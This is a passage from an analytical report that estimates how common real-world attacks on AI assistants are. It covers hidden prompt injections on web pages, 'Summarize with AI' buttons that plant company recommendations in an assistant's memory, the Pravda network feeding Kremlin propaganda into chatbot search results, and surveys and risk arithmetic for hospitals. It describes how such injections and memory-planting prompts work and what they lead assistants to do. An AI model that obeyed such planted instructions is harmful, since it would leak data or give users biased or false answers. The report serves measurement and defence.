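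The estimate could be much too low. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, mostly in English, so they missed unfamiliar wording and text inside images. A website can also show the injection only to AI agents and send a harmless page to Common Crawl. The archive leaves out most social media, which Google said it would examine in a separate study. It also contains no private email, where the security company Barracuda has already found injections. Most importantly, a serious attacker wouldn't place injections at random. Someone who wanted a patient's chart would put the instruction in a document such as a referral letter, which Common Crawl doesn't collect.

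The estimate could also be too high, because injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, which assistants probably read more often than other sites.

### Buttons that plant recommendations

Some companies use "Summarize with AI" buttons to influence assistants more directly. These buttons, found on many websites, open the visitor's own assistant with a request already typed in. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that some of these requests also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores this in its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

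Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. The OECD's incident monitor lists over 50 companies, apparently because the OECD confused the companies with the prompts. All 31 were legitimate businesses, including health services and a security vendor. Free software generates the buttons, so a company needs hardly any technical skill to add one.

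This is an attack rather than ordinary advertising because the user asked for a summary and didn't agree to change the assistant's future advice. A doctor who clicked such a button on a supplement seller's blog might later ask the assistant which supplements have good evidence and get a biased answer, with no sign of where the bias came from.

Google's scan also found promotional injections, including an elaborate one that seemed to come from an automated marketing program. Among the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected from the public web, attempts at promotion outnumbered attempts to steal data by more than 100 to one.

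Microsoft's figures show how many companies tried the method, but little about how well it worked. A prompt sent in one email counts the same as one sent in a million newsletters. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurs in its Copilot. It doesn't say how many people clicked a button or how many assistants stored the instruction. Clicks can be counted, and the report explains how customers can use Microsoft's security products to find staff who clicked such links.

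### Russian propaganda in chatbots' answers

Governments may also plant text for AI systems to find. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because so few people read them (one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month), researchers suspected that the articles were meant for search engines and chatbots.

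The best-known measurement comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. For *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), it asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither.

A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, running each chatbot four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim.

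The second set of questions wasn't obviously easier. Five of the 13 came from NewsGuard's own report, and another five concerned claims so obscure that nobody had publicly debunked them. But NewsGuard asked its questions differently. It asked the chatbots about each claim once neutrally, once as if the claim were true, and once while posing as a propagandist who wanted help, sometimes adding instructions meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards.

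NewsGuard doesn't give separate results for its three kinds of question, which makes its headline figure nearly impossible to interpret. It counted 151 bad answers. The propagandist's questions produced 150 answers, and the other two kinds produced 300. At least six of those 300 were bad, because six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise when NewsGuard asked why the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network. The rate for the 300 could therefore be anywhere from 2%, if those six were the only bad ones, to 50%, if all 151 bad answers were among them.

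The two groups also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning attached, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The share of answers that linked to the network's articles, which takes less judgement to measure, differed much less between the studies, at 12% in NewsGuard's audit and 8% in the later study. Only four of the 34 answers with such links in the later study used them to support a false claim.

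The 5% figure is also uncertain. Each question accounts for 32 of the 416 answers, so one or two unrepresentative questions could change the result substantially. Gemini alone gave 14 of the 21 bad answers. The study took place the month after NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to the problem, so the companies might already have changed something.

### Gaps in the news

NewsGuard concluded that the network had succeeded in corrupting the chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic finds only propaganda. In their study, 14 of the 34 answers that linked to the network were responses to NewsGuard's very specific questions, and the other 20 were responses to questions about obscure claims.

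This explains well when the problem occurs, but it does little to clear the network of blame. An operation that publishes some 20,000 articles every two days will fill many gaps without aiming at any of them, and the user gets the same false answer. Alyukov and colleagues have a stronger case when they doubt that the propaganda has got into the models' training. A chatbot that cites last month's article must have found it by searching, so the links are evidence of a tainted search collection but little evidence about the weights. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, found that almost a fifth of chatbot answers in its tests cited sources linked to the Russian state. However, it considered it impossible to tell from the data available to outsiders whether anyone was manipulating training on a large scale.

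The Global Disinformation Index's (GDI) *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested language models with questions based on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream news hardly covers, such as the capture of a Ukrainian village, which GDI says never happened. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%, though many of these answers included a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers.

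The answers were also inconsistent. GDI asked Mistral about the village eight times, and the replies ranged from a flat statement that Russia had taken it to one that there was no evidence of this. Blocking a list of 191 sites removed the offending websites almost entirely from Claude's search results, but about as many answers agreed with the false claims as before.

The largest test is Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026). They criticise earlier audits for using few questions and not explaining how those questions were chosen. Their own program generated 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. In an article about the results, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, they report that fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based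 questions agreed with the propaganda, and that the share was lower for ordinary questions.

The British think tank Demos got a figure between these extremes, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims made by a single Russian organisation under EU sanctions.

| Study | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |
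| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, a third of the questions hostile | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 34% |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | Supporting or strengthening the claim | About 17% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Thousands, generated from propaganda and news | Agreeing with the propaganda | Under 10% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13, most of them very specific | Confirming the claim | 5% |

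All five figures could be correct. GDI's figure shows how chatbots behave where they are weakest, and Greene and Shapiro's is the best guide to what someone with an ordinary question about the war will read. The type of product also matters. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

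None of these researchers knew how often real people ask such questions. If one conversation in 10,000 touches on a planted claim and the chatbot confirms 5% of those claims, it confirms a planted claim in one conversation in 200,000. The one-in-10,000 figure is hypothetical, and only the companies that run the chatbots could supply the real one. Alyukov and colleagues ask them to publish summary data on how people use their products.

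Medicine has data voids too. If only the sellers of a new supplement have written about it, a search-based assistant will find only their claims, whether or not anyone planned it.

### Asking the people in charge

Surveys can reveal attacks that leave no trace on the public web. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Kathrin Grosse and co-authors took up the more basic question of whether the attacks that academics study could happen in practice. They compared the assumptions behind the six most-studied kinds of attack with 271 industry practitioners' descriptions of their own AI systems. All six were possible in some real systems, but academics often assumed that the attacker had information that outsiders seldom get.

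This is a reason to discount some laboratory results, particularly those for attacks that require the model's weights or a good sample of its training data. It applies less to indirect prompt injection, because an attacker who can send the hospital a letter may need to know very little about the model.

Later surveys have asked about attacks themselves. In spring 2025 the research company Gartner asked 302 cybersecurity leaders about the previous 12 months, and 32% said their organisation had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompts. The figure counts organisations rather than attacks, so a single clumsy attempt counts the same as a successful theft. Organisations that never check their logs will also tend to answer no.

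The 32% figure is compatible with a rate of 8 injections per million web pages. An organisation whose assistants read 50,000 random web pages in a year would have about a 33% chance of encountering at least one injection, which would most likely be a prank or a complaint about scraping.

In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 13% of the 600 organisations studied reported a breach of their AI models or applications. However, all 600 had suffered a data breach of some kind, so the share among organisations in general must be lower, perhaps much lower. A breach of an AI application also needn't involve an adversarial attack. For example, the DeepSeek database that anyone could open would count as a breach.

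### The missing denominators

A hospital that wanted to know its expected loss from attacks would have to multiply three numbers:

expected loss per year = uses exposed to an attack × share of those attacks that succeed × average loss per success

For hidden text on random web pages, Khodayari and colleagues give rough figures for the first two. For email and private documents, which matter more to a hospital, there is no public figure for the first. Assistant providers are in the best position to produce one, because they know how many documents their products read and how many their filters flag. Most of the flagged documents may be false alarms, but a provider could have people check a sample.

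The share of attacks that succeed is harder to measure in real use. Decoys would help detect data theft. A hospital could create a chart for a patient who doesn't exist and include a web address that appears nowhere else, much as Dragos did in its experiment with AI services. Any visit to the address would reveal a leak, though it wouldn't show whether an injection had caused it. Altered summaries would give no similar signal, and because assistants also make mistakes in ordinary use, a reviewer who found an error would have little reason to suspect an attack.

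The average loss is the least known of the three. The confirmed cases range from an unwanted program on a few thousand computers to a cryptocurrency theft in which the victim recovered most of the funds. Neither helps much in estimating the harm from a leaked psychiatric record or an allergy missing from a patient's chart.

A hospital can estimate its own exposure by checking a random sample of incoming documents for hidden instructions. If staff check 10,000 documents and find none, they can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For an assistant that reads 1,000 documents a day, that still allows for up to about 110 injections a year. If 0.5% of them worked, there would be up to one successful attack roughly every two years. To lower that limit to one every 20 years, staff would have to check 100,000 documents and again find nothing.
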